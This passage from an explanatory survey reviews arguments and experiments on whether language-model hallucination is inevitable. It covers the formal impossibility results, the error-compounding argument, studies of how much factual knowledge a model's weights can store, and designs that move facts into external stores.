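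The proof defines the truth only after the models have answered, so that it contradicts them. In the third theorem that truth is computable, so some other program would answer every question in that world correctly. The theorem therefore rules out a training procedure that succeeds in every possible world, but it does not show that models must fail in ours. Xu and colleagues say the result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it. That is not enough, because real facts, such as Adam Kalai's birthday, were not chosen to contradict the answers of models such as DeepSeek.

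*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* illustrates the problem with a tester who asks a model for 1 + 1. The model answers 2, and the tester replies that the answer is 3. After retraining, the model answers 3, and the tester changes the answer to 4. When the model eventually replies "I don't know", the tester marks that wrong too. Any model fails in such a world, but its errors have little to do with what people mean by hallucination. The paper also objects that real inputs and outputs have a maximum length, so the number of possible questions is finite and a model could in theory memorise every answer. This is correct but doesn't help in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ inputs of 20 tokens.

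Xu and colleagues treat abstention inconsistently. Their formal definition counts "I don't know" as an error because it differs from the one correct output. But in their discussion, they write that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model can decline any number of questions before it answers one. If abstention is not an error, the theorem applies only to the answers a model gives to questions outside its training data. Each of those answers is false in some possible world. The same is true of any claim that goes beyond the evidence, and we can't infer from this how often such claims are false in the actual world.

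They also do not apply to models that get information about the truth from a source other than training examples, such as a search engine or a database. Many current assistants have access to both.

### Problems that are too hard to compute

A related argument relies on ordinary-looking problems that take more computation than a language model performs, rather than on a truth designed to make the model wrong. Xu and colleagues give the example of listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ such strings, about 10¹⁵ when n is 50. Existing models run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, so they cannot complete the list for large n. A model with more layers has the same limitation.

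*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* restates a version based on the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program, so a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would produce the algorithm that Turing proved impossible.

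This argument is sound, and unlike the diagonal construction it concerns questions that people ask, since programmers want to know whether their loops will terminate. But it requires the model to answer yes or no. A program could instead run the code for one minute, reply "it stops" if the code stops, and reply "I don't know" otherwise. It would never make a false statement, although it would leave many questions unanswered. A model that is asked for 10¹⁵ strings can likewise reply that the list is too long. Computational limits restrict a model's capability by making some correct answers unreachable, but they don't force it to present a false answer as true.

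### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but deny that it has practical consequences. They prove a stronger form of it, in which a single ground truth causes every computable model to err on infinitely many inputs. That ground truth cannot be computable, because a program that computed it would be a model without errors. They also drop the assumption that each question has only one correct answer. For example, they accept the reply that the continuum hypothesis can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics as an answer to "Is the continuum hypothesis true?"

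Their reply depends on the difference between how many questions a model gets wrong and how likely a user is to ask one of them. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly gets infinitely many wrong, but the chance that a user's question is one of those is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

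Suzuki and colleagues define the hallucination probability as the chance that a model gives an unacceptable output to a question drawn from a given distribution. They prove that, for any ground truth and any distribution of questions, some training procedure can bring this probability as close to zero as desired, provided it has enough correct examples. The proof uses a "rote memorizer" that stores the questions and answers it has seen and returns a blank for anything else. This works because almost all questions drawn from the distribution are shorter than some length. There are only finitely many questions below that length, so a large enough sample will include nearly all of those that come up with any frequency.

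For an alphabet of 27 symbols and questions of up to 20 characters, the formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples, far more than anyone could collect. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, if nothing is assumed about the structure of language, every other procedure needs exponentially growing amounts of data too. They conclude that a successful model has to exploit regularities in language. Their result therefore refutes an inference from the diagonal argument, but it does not mean that hallucination rates will fall to zero. It implies that any errors users regularly meet come from the data or the training method, both of which developers can change.

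In the proof, a blank reply to an unseen question counts as an error unless a blank is acceptable. If it counted as an abstention instead, the rote memorizer would never hallucinate, even with ten training examples, just like the lookup table in the earlier counterexample. Much of the dispute over whether hallucination is inevitable therefore depends on how blank replies are scored.

### Questions unlike anything in the training data

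The guarantee from Suzuki and colleagues assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* accepts the guarantee under that assumption but denies that the assumption holds. It argues that an intelligent system has to deal with an unlimited range of places, times and tasks, and that past regularities may not extend to them. The paper borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same hour every day, concludes that it always will be, and is then slaughtered.

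The paper separates three sources of error. The first is outdated knowledge, such as naming a former capital after the capital has moved, which the paper doesn't count as hallucination. The second is false memorisation, in which a model contradicts a fact that was in its training data. Developers can in principle correct every such case, because the training data are finite. The third, which the paper regards as inevitable, is false generalisation, in which a model extends what it has learned to a new case and gets it wrong. Several extensions usually fit the same data equally well, so the data don't determine which is right. The paper supports this with the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is better than another when averaged over all possible problems.

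It also rejects two remedies. A second model that detects false answers would also have to generalise to new cases, so it would make its own errors. Replying "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question would reduce the model to a database, whereas a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x ought to be able to work out 1 × 2, even if it has never seen that question.

The argument proves less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no finite experience can guarantee that a learner's next answer is correct, which is Hume's point about induction rather than a new theorem, and applies equally to people. The lack of a guarantee does not determine how often errors occur. An imperfect detector can still remove most of the false answers it examines. The paper acknowledges that developers can often make hallucinations rare or negligible in restricted domains.

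The example of 1 × 2 also suggests an answer to the objection against abstaining. A model can abstain selectively. It could answer 1 × 2, because the rule for doubling determines the answer, and decline to guess a stranger's birthday, which no rule determines. It would sometimes misjudge which kind of question it faced, but a false conclusion that it had stated as uncertain would be an error, not a hallucination. The open-world argument shows that some errors of generalisation will remain as long as models attempt new problems, but it doesn't show that models must state those errors with confidence.

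### Covering everything without producing anything false

Other researchers study what a model gives up by avoiding false statements. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies a game between an adversary and a generator. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or all true statements. The adversary secretly picks one language from a list of candidates and reveals its members one by one, in any order, so that every member eventually appears. After each new example, the generator outputs a string it has not yet seen, and it gets no feedback on whether that string belongs to the language. The generator wins if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the secret language.

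Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm wins this game for every countable list of candidates, meaning any list whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The result is surprising because E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that identifying the secret language is impossible for most such lists. It shows that a generator can reach a point after which it produces nothing false, even against an adversary and without any assumption about probabilities.

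To avoid invalid strings, the algorithm draws its outputs from smaller and smaller parts of the language, so it loses breadth. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) conclude in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most lists of candidate languages, a generator can't avoid invalid strings and still be able to produce every valid one.

A small example with numbers in place of sentences shows why. Suppose the candidate languages are "all integers" and, for each integer i, "i and everything above it". After seeing 7, 5 and 9, a generator can safely output 10, 11 and 12, because every candidate that contains 5 also contains those numbers. Now suppose the generator must also cover the whole language. The adversary begins with 0, 1, 2, 3 and continues upward. The secret language might be "0 and above", so the generator must eventually settle on exactly those numbers and exclude −1.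 The adversary then reveals −1 and continues as if the language were "−1 and above". Once the generator has adjusted, the adversary reveals −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the language is "all integers", yet the generator has repeatedly left out valid numbers. If it had included the negative numbers from the start, it would have produced invalid output whenever the language was "0 and above".

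Kalavasis and colleagues first proved the impossibility for a large class of generators, including models that produce text one token at a time. The result holds whether the examples are random or chosen by an adversary. Their later paper, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), removes the restriction on generators and shows that validity with full breadth is possible exactly when the generator could also identify the secret language. Allowing the generator to miss a finite number of valid strings helps only a little. The task remains impossible for the regular languages, a family of patterns far simpler than any human language.

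These theorems set a very strict standard. A generator counts as hallucinating if it can produce even one invalid string, however small the probability, and it lacks full breadth if there is even one valid string it can never produce. Users would not notice either condition. Abstaining is not an error in this framework, but it reduces breadth. The result therefore describes a trade-off between avoiding hallucination and achieving full breadth, and an assistant that could state most of what is true and nothing false would be very useful.

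Researchers have since studied how much breadth a valid generator can keep, often measuring breadth by density, which is roughly the share of the language that the generator covers. Kalavasis and colleagues report that Kleinberg and Wei have since designed an algorithm that stops hallucinating and still covers a substantial fraction of the language. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) still treats the question of breadth as central to the field.

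Three other papers from 2026 examine what a generator gains if it may hallucinate occasionally:

- *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) allows errors to continue forever, provided that their share of the output shrinks towards zero. This gives the generator an advantage only if the adversary permanently withholds a large part of the language. The generator can then discover some of the hidden strings by trying them.
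- *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) requires the generator to produce strings in good time as well as eventually. Generators that never err then face strong impossibility results, and a small number of hallucinations makes broad coverage possible.
- *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs collections of languages that no generator can handle below a chosen hallucination rate, however little of the language it covers. These collections cannot be countable, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm needs no lasting errors on any countable one.

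The second result resembles the earlier point about scientific discovery, that a system which must propose new truths will also propose some falsehoods.

Kalavasis and colleagues also show that their impossibility theorem no longer applies if the generator sees labelled examples of invalid strings along with valid ones. It can then achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable list of candidates. In the example with integers, once the generator has seen 0 and a label marking −1 as invalid, it can infer that the language is "0 and above". Post-training supplies such labels whenever a person or an automatic check marks an answer as wrong. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of labels, so it doesn't show how much a realistic number would help. Even so, it shows that the conflict arises from missing information that later training can provide, which supports the view that developers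 can treat hallucination as a separate problem.

### Errors that build up with length

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, popularised a much simpler argument in talks in 2023. It assumes that each token a model produces has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, that these errors are independent, and that the model can't recover from them. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as answers get longer. LeCun concluded that the problem can't be fixed without a major redesign of models that generate text token by token.

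| Error probability per token | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that errors are independent is implausible, because most of the tokens in an answer carry little risk. In a sentence about when someone was born, nearly all the risk is in the date. Suppose that answers are 100 tokens long and contain one wrong token on average, which is an error rate of 1% per token. If the errors are independent, only 37% of answers are free of them. If they are concentrated in a tenth of the answers, with ten errors in each, the average rate per token is the same but 90% of answers contain no error.

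The assumption that errors are irreversible matters even more. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token but, once wrong, a 10% chance per token of correcting the mistake. The probability that it is in error then levels off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%, however long the answer becomes. Without correction, the probability would be 63% after 100 tokens and more than 99% after 500.

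A defender of the formula could reply that e should include only errors from which the model never recovers. Each position then needs its own value of e, and the chance of a correct answer is the product of all the values of 1 − e. This version of the formula is true by definition, but it does not imply exponential decline unless e stays above some fixed level throughout the answer, which the argument does not show. The overall error rate does not show it either, because models may correct many of their errors.

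Models that reason before they answer show that longer output is not always less reliable. DeepSeek-R1 reliably counts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" by spelling out the word, even though this takes many more tokens than stating a number. There is still reason to check work before presenting it, because an early mistake can affect the rest of the output. For instance, a model may give a wrong answer in its first sentence and spend the rest of the reply justifying it.

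The formula also has little bearing on the most familiar hallucinations. A false birthday takes only a few tokens, so errors have hardly any length over which to accumulate. The model gets it wrong because it never learned the date. LeCun's argument also doesn't require treating "I don't know" as an error. If the set of correct answers includes it, a model that abstains early gives a short answer and has very little opportunity to go wrong.

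### Blaming the transformer

Ackermann and Emanuilov reject OpenAI's explanation that models keep hallucinating because tests reward guessing over abstaining. They argue that a system can only guess if it has the option of not answering, and that a transformer lacks this option because it always produces another token. However, "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, so having to produce text doesn't force a model to produce a false statement. Ackermann and Emanuilov expect a model to produce the phrase only in contexts similar to those where it appeared in the training text.

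Proponents of the architectural view expect sparse training text to produce invented biographical details, nonexistent references and spurious causal links. The singleton-rate analysis predicts much the same errors for any calibrated model, so finding them doesn't help decide between the two explanations. The diagonal argument doesn't help either, because the theorems of Xu and colleagues apply to every computable model regardless of its design. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* nevertheless cites them in support of the architectural view.

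For their experiments, Ackermann and Emanuilov built a set of 17,726 questions and answers about rivers in the United States, mostly from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Their external checker, the Licensing Oracle, used a store of 118,047 facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. A system that retrieved facts from this store and used the checker answered 89.1% of questions correctly and gave no false answers. The results on 595 questions about philosophers were almost identical.

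This shows that a checker which already has the facts can stop a model from contradicting them, at least for facts that fit such a format. It doesn't rule out that something else could reduce false answers as much. The conditions were also favourable, since the evaluation assumed that the system extracted every claim perfectly, and a language model had supplied about 15% of the attributes in the store.

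The case against incentives rests on a single small model, Gemma 3 4B, which has about four billion parameters. Ackermann and Emanuilov fine-tuned it on data in which "I don't know" replaced the wrong answers. Only 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate, and it abstained in 63.7% of the cases where it should have. They describe the first figure as barely better than chance, which they put at 50%. But random abstention would be appropriate 50% of the time only if half the questions called for it. They also ran each condition only once.

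The experiment also didn't vary the incentive that OpenAI's explanation concerns. The model learned from examples of abstention rather than from rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones, so the result is weak evidence about what such incentives could achieve. It is even weaker evidence that transformers in general have no usable signal of what they don't know.

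## Whether facts and skills are stored apart in a model

The Licensing Oracle kept its facts in a database outside the model. An ordinary language model stores everything it has learned in one set of weights, from the rules of grammar to the founding dates of universities. Facts and skills are physically separable if they occupy different parts of those weights. Researchers have studied this by measuring how much a model can store, comparing successive generations of models, removing components from trained models, and training models that never learn certain facts.

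### How many facts fit in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. Each gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A program picked most of these details at random from fixed lists, so the information in a biography is easy to count in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. A birth date, one of 67,200 possibilities, takes about 16 bits, and a university, one of 300, takes about 8. The city of work adds almost nothing because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters. The whole biography holds about 48 bits, not counting the name.

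After enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter (a single weight). With some fine-tuning, they could answer questions about the people, so they had not simply memorised the wording. At 2 bits per parameter, one biography takes up the equivalent of about 24 parameters, and a model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

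Reaching 2 bits per parameter took about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. With 100 exposures, models stored only about 1 bit per parameter, so rare facts take more parameters to store and are also hard to learn. Storing each weight with 8 bits of precision didn't reduce capacity, but using 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Models without feed-forward layers, which researchers often describe as a transformer's memory for facts, also came close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, so storing facts doesn't require a particular type of component.

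Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used another method and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how many bits the trained models saved in describing those strings. A similar experiment with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.78 bits per parameter for a different family of small transformers. The figure evidently depends on the model, the training and the material, but in all three studies capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

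*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) uses the founding years of institutions as an example. If an institution could have opened in any of about 500 years, its founding year takes about 9 bits to store. A billion such facts take 9 billion bits, which requires about 4.5 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter, or 2.5 billion at 3.6 bits. These figures leave out the institutions' names. If the names came from a trillion possible ones, recording which exist would take at least another 10 bits per institution, more than doubling the total.

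Founding years are arbitrary facts, so a model has to store each one, however well it is designed. A skill such as addition takes far less storage, because one rule replaces any number of stored sums.

No current model could store all of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly one two-thousandth of the text. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to replace memorised detail with general patterns. Allen-Zhu and Li observed that stored facts also compete with each other for capacity. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell twentyfold. Putting a marker, such as a website's domain name,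 at the start of each useful passage reduced the loss to about twofold.

These experiments suggest that facts and skills draw on a shared pool of capacity, as Guo and Li also argued. The two could still be stored separately, just as two programs can keep separate files on the same disk, but any capacity used for one would be unavailable for the other.

### Comparing facts and skills across generations of models

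If better training methods can compress skills but not arbitrary facts, newer models should be more skilled than older models of the same size without knowing more facts. Under the proposed "Densing Law", capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tested whether factual recall follows this law. Li first published the study in April 2026 and later revised it in response to criticism.

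The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Many are about when an institution was founded or what a particular computer scientist works on. Li excluded questions that a model could answer by applying a rule, such as arithmetic on dates. The tiers are based on the answers of six models of increasing capability. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. Tier 7 contains questions that none of the six answered correctly.

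A model's score is its average share of correct answers over the seven tiers, with no penalty for wrong ones. Li compared the scores and sizes of 93 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, which range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points, and size alone explained 91% of the variation in scores. Li cites earlier work on the BLOOM models that agrees with this result, in which accuracy on rare facts rose with the logarithm of model size. Li also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

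To test the Densing Law, Li added release dates to the analysis for 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Doubling a model's size added about 4.5 points out of 100 to its score. If progress had the same effect as doubling the size every 3.5 months, scores at a fixed size should rise by about 1.3 points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33 points.

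For models of a fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond, which tests skill at reasoning through difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. On SimpleQA, which tests short facts, they rose by 0.03 points a month, though Li had SimpleQA scores for only ten models. Letting models reason before they answered Li's questions raised scores by 2.3 points on average but did not help on the most obscure tier. Li concludes that reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored.

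This is good evidence that facts and skills respond differently to advances in training, but weaker evidence about where a model stores them. Li's argument assumes that a model's parameters divide into shares for facts, procedures and language, and none of the tests looked inside a model. Developers may also have concentrated on reasoning and code rather than obscure facts, in which case recall would have stayed flat even if it could have improved.

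Mixture-of-experts models contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Li found that the total number of parameters in these models predicted factual recall better (R² = 0.67) than the number active on any one token (R² = 0.41), which suggests that facts are spread across all the experts. Consistent with this, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time, but its capacity to store facts was only 1.3 times lower per parameter than that of an ordinary model.

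The study also suggests that whether a model has stored a fact depends on how often text states that fact, rather than on how famous its subject is. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention when it opened. For the most prominent institutions and places in the test, models got the name right 73% of the time on average but the founding year only 47%. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%.

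Models also differed widely in how often they guessed. On the three most obscure tiers, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version had hallucination rates of 98–99%, while the small versions of GPT-5, released later in 2025, had rates of 3–4%.

### Criticism of the study

In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, two researchers reran Li's analysis and found serious faults in the first version. That version's score penalized wrong answers, and Li's code raised negative tier scores to zero, although Li's paper said it did not. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess a lot. The two researchers also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about computer scientists, mostly because several researchers shared a name.

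Li had used the test to estimate the sizes of models whose developers do not disclose them. Correcting both faults cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, without outside review. Li also agreed that the method could not reliably estimate the size of such models. The revised paper removes the penalty and 89 of the questions, and gives ranges instead of single figures. Its range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters.

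Even in the revised analysis, the 90% prediction interval extends about threefold in each direction, and few of the open models have a trillion parameters or more. The scoring also treats a model that doesn't know an answer the same as one that knows it and declines to give it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the tier 5 questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. Li is still the study's only author, and a coding agent also wrote the revised paper.

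The criticism weakens the comparison between facts and skills less, because that comparison does not depend on the size of any secret model. The two researchers retested for a time trend, adjusting for developer and model family, leaving out the open models that had set the tiers, and scoring with and without the faulty method. The trend stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero every time, well below the rise the Densing Law predicts. They add that the law was never meant to cover the recall of rare facts, so the result limits the law's scope but does not refute it.

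They were less convinced by the mixture-of-experts comparison. Most models in the sample have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range makes any relationship harder to see. The typical error in predicting a model's size was a factor of 1.69 for active parameters and 1.49 for total parameters, a much smaller difference than the R² values suggest.

### Cutting memorised text out of a trained model

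More direct evidence about storage comes from editing a model's weights and testing which abilities remain. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for weights that a model uses only to recite particular passages. They used the curvature of the loss, which describes how quickly a model's predictions get worse as its weights move in a given direction.

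Moving along a direction that many different texts rely on harms the predictions for all of them, so the direction stays curved when averaged over a large sample. A direction that serves a single memorised passage strongly affects that passage but hardly anything else, so it looks flat on average. Removing the flat directions should therefore erase memorised passages and leave shared abilities in place.

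Merullo and colleagues estimated the curvature of the open model OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens of text. They edited the feed-forward blocks in three of its 32 layers. In each block, they split two weight matrices into components, kept enough of the most curved ones to account for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They then compared the edited model with the original on several kinds of task.

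| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The model lost most of its ability to recite passages, while its logical reasoning barely changed. Its recall of ordinary facts declined by an amount in between, and declined more for rarer facts. Its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive, one of the rarest types of fact in the test, fell by 78%, but its accuracy at naming a country's largest city hardly changed. Common facts seem to rely on the same directions as general abilities, while rare facts seem to rely on more specialised ones.

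The separation is far from complete. The model kept at least 74% of its performance at answering factual questions from memory, and the edit made it somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

Arithmetic errors are the biggest problem for the idea that facts can be removed from a model without harming its skills. When asked for the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word and correctly reduced the problem to 20 + 80 + 160, but it gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. On a harder exam, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

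Merullo and colleagues offer two possible explanations. A model of this size may have memorised many sums as if they were facts, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that little else uses. In the first case, arithmetic is less of a skill in this model than it appears. In the second, curvature separates widely used abilities from narrowly used ones, rather than skills from facts. They also warn that further training may bring back the erased passages.

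### Training models without names

An alternative to editing is to keep facts out of the weights from the start, rather than separate them from skills after training has mixed the two. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in the training text with placeholders, but kept numbers and dates. A sentence about where Barack Obama was born became one about where "PERSON74" was born. The placeholder stayed the same within a document but changed between documents, so the model could follow a story without learning anything lasting about Obama.

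When someone uses the model, software replaces the names in the question and in any supplied text, and puts them back in the answer. The model has no store of facts, so it can answer a question about a named entity only if the user or a search tool supplies a relevant document.

Cohen and colleagues trained matching pairs of models on the same text, one with the placeholders and one without. In one experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they also varied how many detected names they replaced. The table gives average accuracy on factual questions, with and without supplied text, and on everyday reasoning.

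| Share of detected names replaced | Facts from memory | Facts with text supplied | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 43.1% | 55.6% |
| 50% | 20.9% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| 75% | 9.0% | 47.3% | 58.4% |
| 100% | 2.9% | 48.1% | 60.8% |

Replacing names with placeholders in the training text almost eliminated recall and raised the other two scores. Replacing random tokens instead gave much smaller gains, so the improvement doesn't come merely from making the text harder to predict. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, a one-billion-parameter model trained with placeholders averaged 65.8, while an otherwise identical model trained without them averaged 64.4.

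Training with placeholders also improved calibration and discrimination. Cohen and colleagues used the probability of the first token in an answer as the model's confidence. For models trained on 20 billion tokens and answering from supplied text, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 10.4 to 7.6 percentage points, and AUROC rose from 0.768 to 0.806. In one example, the supplied evidence did not settle whether Taylor Swift had written a song about artificial intelligence. The ordinary model called the claim false, while the model trained with placeholders answered that there was not enough information.

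Removing facts that a model had already learned was much harder. When Cohen and colleagues continued training an ordinary model on text that had placeholders in place of facts, its accuracy from memory fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%.

These results are the strongest evidence so far that a model can learn to read and reason without learning facts about named things. But the models had at most three billion parameters and learned from at most 20 billion tokens, a tiny amount by current standards. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned them separately for each test. Small models have less spare capacity than large ones, so they may gain more from not having to memorise names. And although the models are called "knowledgeless", they still learned a great deal from ordinary text, such as how people show agreement and how microwaves heat things.

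### Moving facts into a separate store

Other designs keep the facts but store them outside the main weights. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) used a language model to mark up a roughly three-billion-token version of Wikipedia, and extracted 54.6 million facts for a database. Each fact links an entity and a relation to a value, such as Napoleon and "birth date" to 15 August 1769. During training, a database lookup appeared in the text just before each value, and the loss excluded the value. Training therefore taught the model to look up Napoleon's birth date but did not reward memorising it. The model still stored general knowledge in its weights, such as the fact that people have mothers and places of birth.

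Zhao and colleagues had the models write short biographies and measured the share of claims that a trusted source supported. For a model with 382 million parameters, the score rose from 14.0 to 31.9, close to the 34.0 of LLaMA2-7B, an ordinary model about 18 times larger. On a test of completing factual statements, the score rose from 52.0% to 58.1%. Scores on five tests of language understanding stayed about the same. Developers could also make the model forget a fact by deleting it from the database, without further training.

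Even so, about two-thirds of the claims in the smaller model's biographies lacked support. Moving facts into a database means the model doesn't have to memorise them, but it can still search for the wrong thing, fail to find a match, or write a claim without looking it up.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same group, replaces the written lookups with more flexible numerical vectors. In its tests, a model with 360 million parameters matched GPT-4o-mini and beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short facts. The model also had lower perplexity than models trained on 40 times as much data. A model this small could not hold so many obscure facts in its weights, so the result shows how much recall a separate store can supply, but not whether the model reasons as well as the much larger ones.

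In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), Apple's researchers store facts in a separate set of trained weights rather than in a database. A small "anchor" model processes every input and fetches extra blocks of weights from a large memory bank, depending on the subject. The bank has four levels, and each level divides subjects 16 times more finely than the one above it. If each block contains one million parameters, the model fetches only four million of the bank's roughly 70 billion parameters for an input.

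This arrangement also protects rare facts from being forgotten. In an ordinary model, training on a new passage can overwrite what the model learned from an unrelated one. A block at the deepest level is used about 65,000 times less often than the anchor model, and only for closely related text, so training on unrelated passages rarely changes it. Common knowledge is stored in the anchor model and the upper levels, and specific knowledge in the deeper levels. Performance rose steadily as the bank grew.

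DeepSeek's Engram, presented in January 2026, applies a similar idea to short sequences of words. A phrase such as a person's full name serves as the key to an entry in a large table of trained vectors, and the model adds the entry to its calculations. DeepSeek compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model that had the same total size and amount of computation. Engram did better on tests of knowledge, but also on reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek attributes this to the early layers no longer having to reconstruct familiar phrases, which leaves more of the network free for harder work. When its researchers switched off the table in a trained model, factual recall fell steeply, while reading comprehension largely survived.

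### The "cognitive core"

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, combines these ideas in his proposal for a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that trades most encyclopaedic knowledge for better reasoning and tool use. In his example, the model would not store the date William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would recognise the name and could look the date up.

Li's findings support the proposal on grounds of efficiency. If skills keep needing fewer weights to store and facts do not, a growing share of a large model's weights will store facts that a search could supply. Experiments by Cohen and colleagues suggest that a small model may even read better without those facts. Looking up dates instead of recalling them could also make a model more reliable, since it would have fewer chances to recall them wrongly.

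The main objection is that skilled work depends on facts that nobody thinks to look up. A model that reviews a patient's diet and prescriptions must already store the fact that grapefruit interferes with some drugs, or nothing will prompt it to search for the details. A programmer's skill includes knowing of thousands of library functions with arbitrary names. Questions that require several connected facts are harder, because the answer to one lookup determines what to look up next. Zhao and colleagues place such questions outside the scope of their system.

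Reading also draws on stored facts. A news report that "Downing Street declined to comment" makes sense only to someone who knows that the British prime minister works there. If a placeholder replaced the name, the reader couldn't tell who had declined. The tests that Cohen and colleagues used seldom depend on such knowledge, because each supplied text contains the answer and the everyday questions concern things like bricks and microwaves. Good scores on those tests don't show that a model without names could follow a newspaper or a legal contract.

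Karpathy's version partly answers the objection, because the core still recognises William the Conqueror's name. The remaining disagreement is about how much knowledge the core needs. A useful criterion from Zhao and colleagues is to keep knowledge that applies in many contexts and move out facts that matter in only one. Birthdays and founding years belong in the second group. They are also the facts for which Kalai and colleagues predict the most hallucination, so a separate store could help most with them.

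But a cognitive core will look up the end of William's reign only if it detects that it doesn't know the date.

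## Whether models can tell what they know

Abstaining and looking up a fact both depend on the model detecting that it lacks the fact. Abstaining can remove only errors that the model can tell apart from its right answers, so much of the dispute depends on how well models can do this.

### How good the signal has to be

Discrimination, as measured by AUROC, limits what abstention can do. Suppose a model gives three right answers with 90%, 80% and 50% confidence, and two wrong ones with 70% and 30%. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. To withhold both wrong answers, the model must abstain whenever its confidence is 70% or lower, which also withholds one of the three right answers, the one with 50% confidence.

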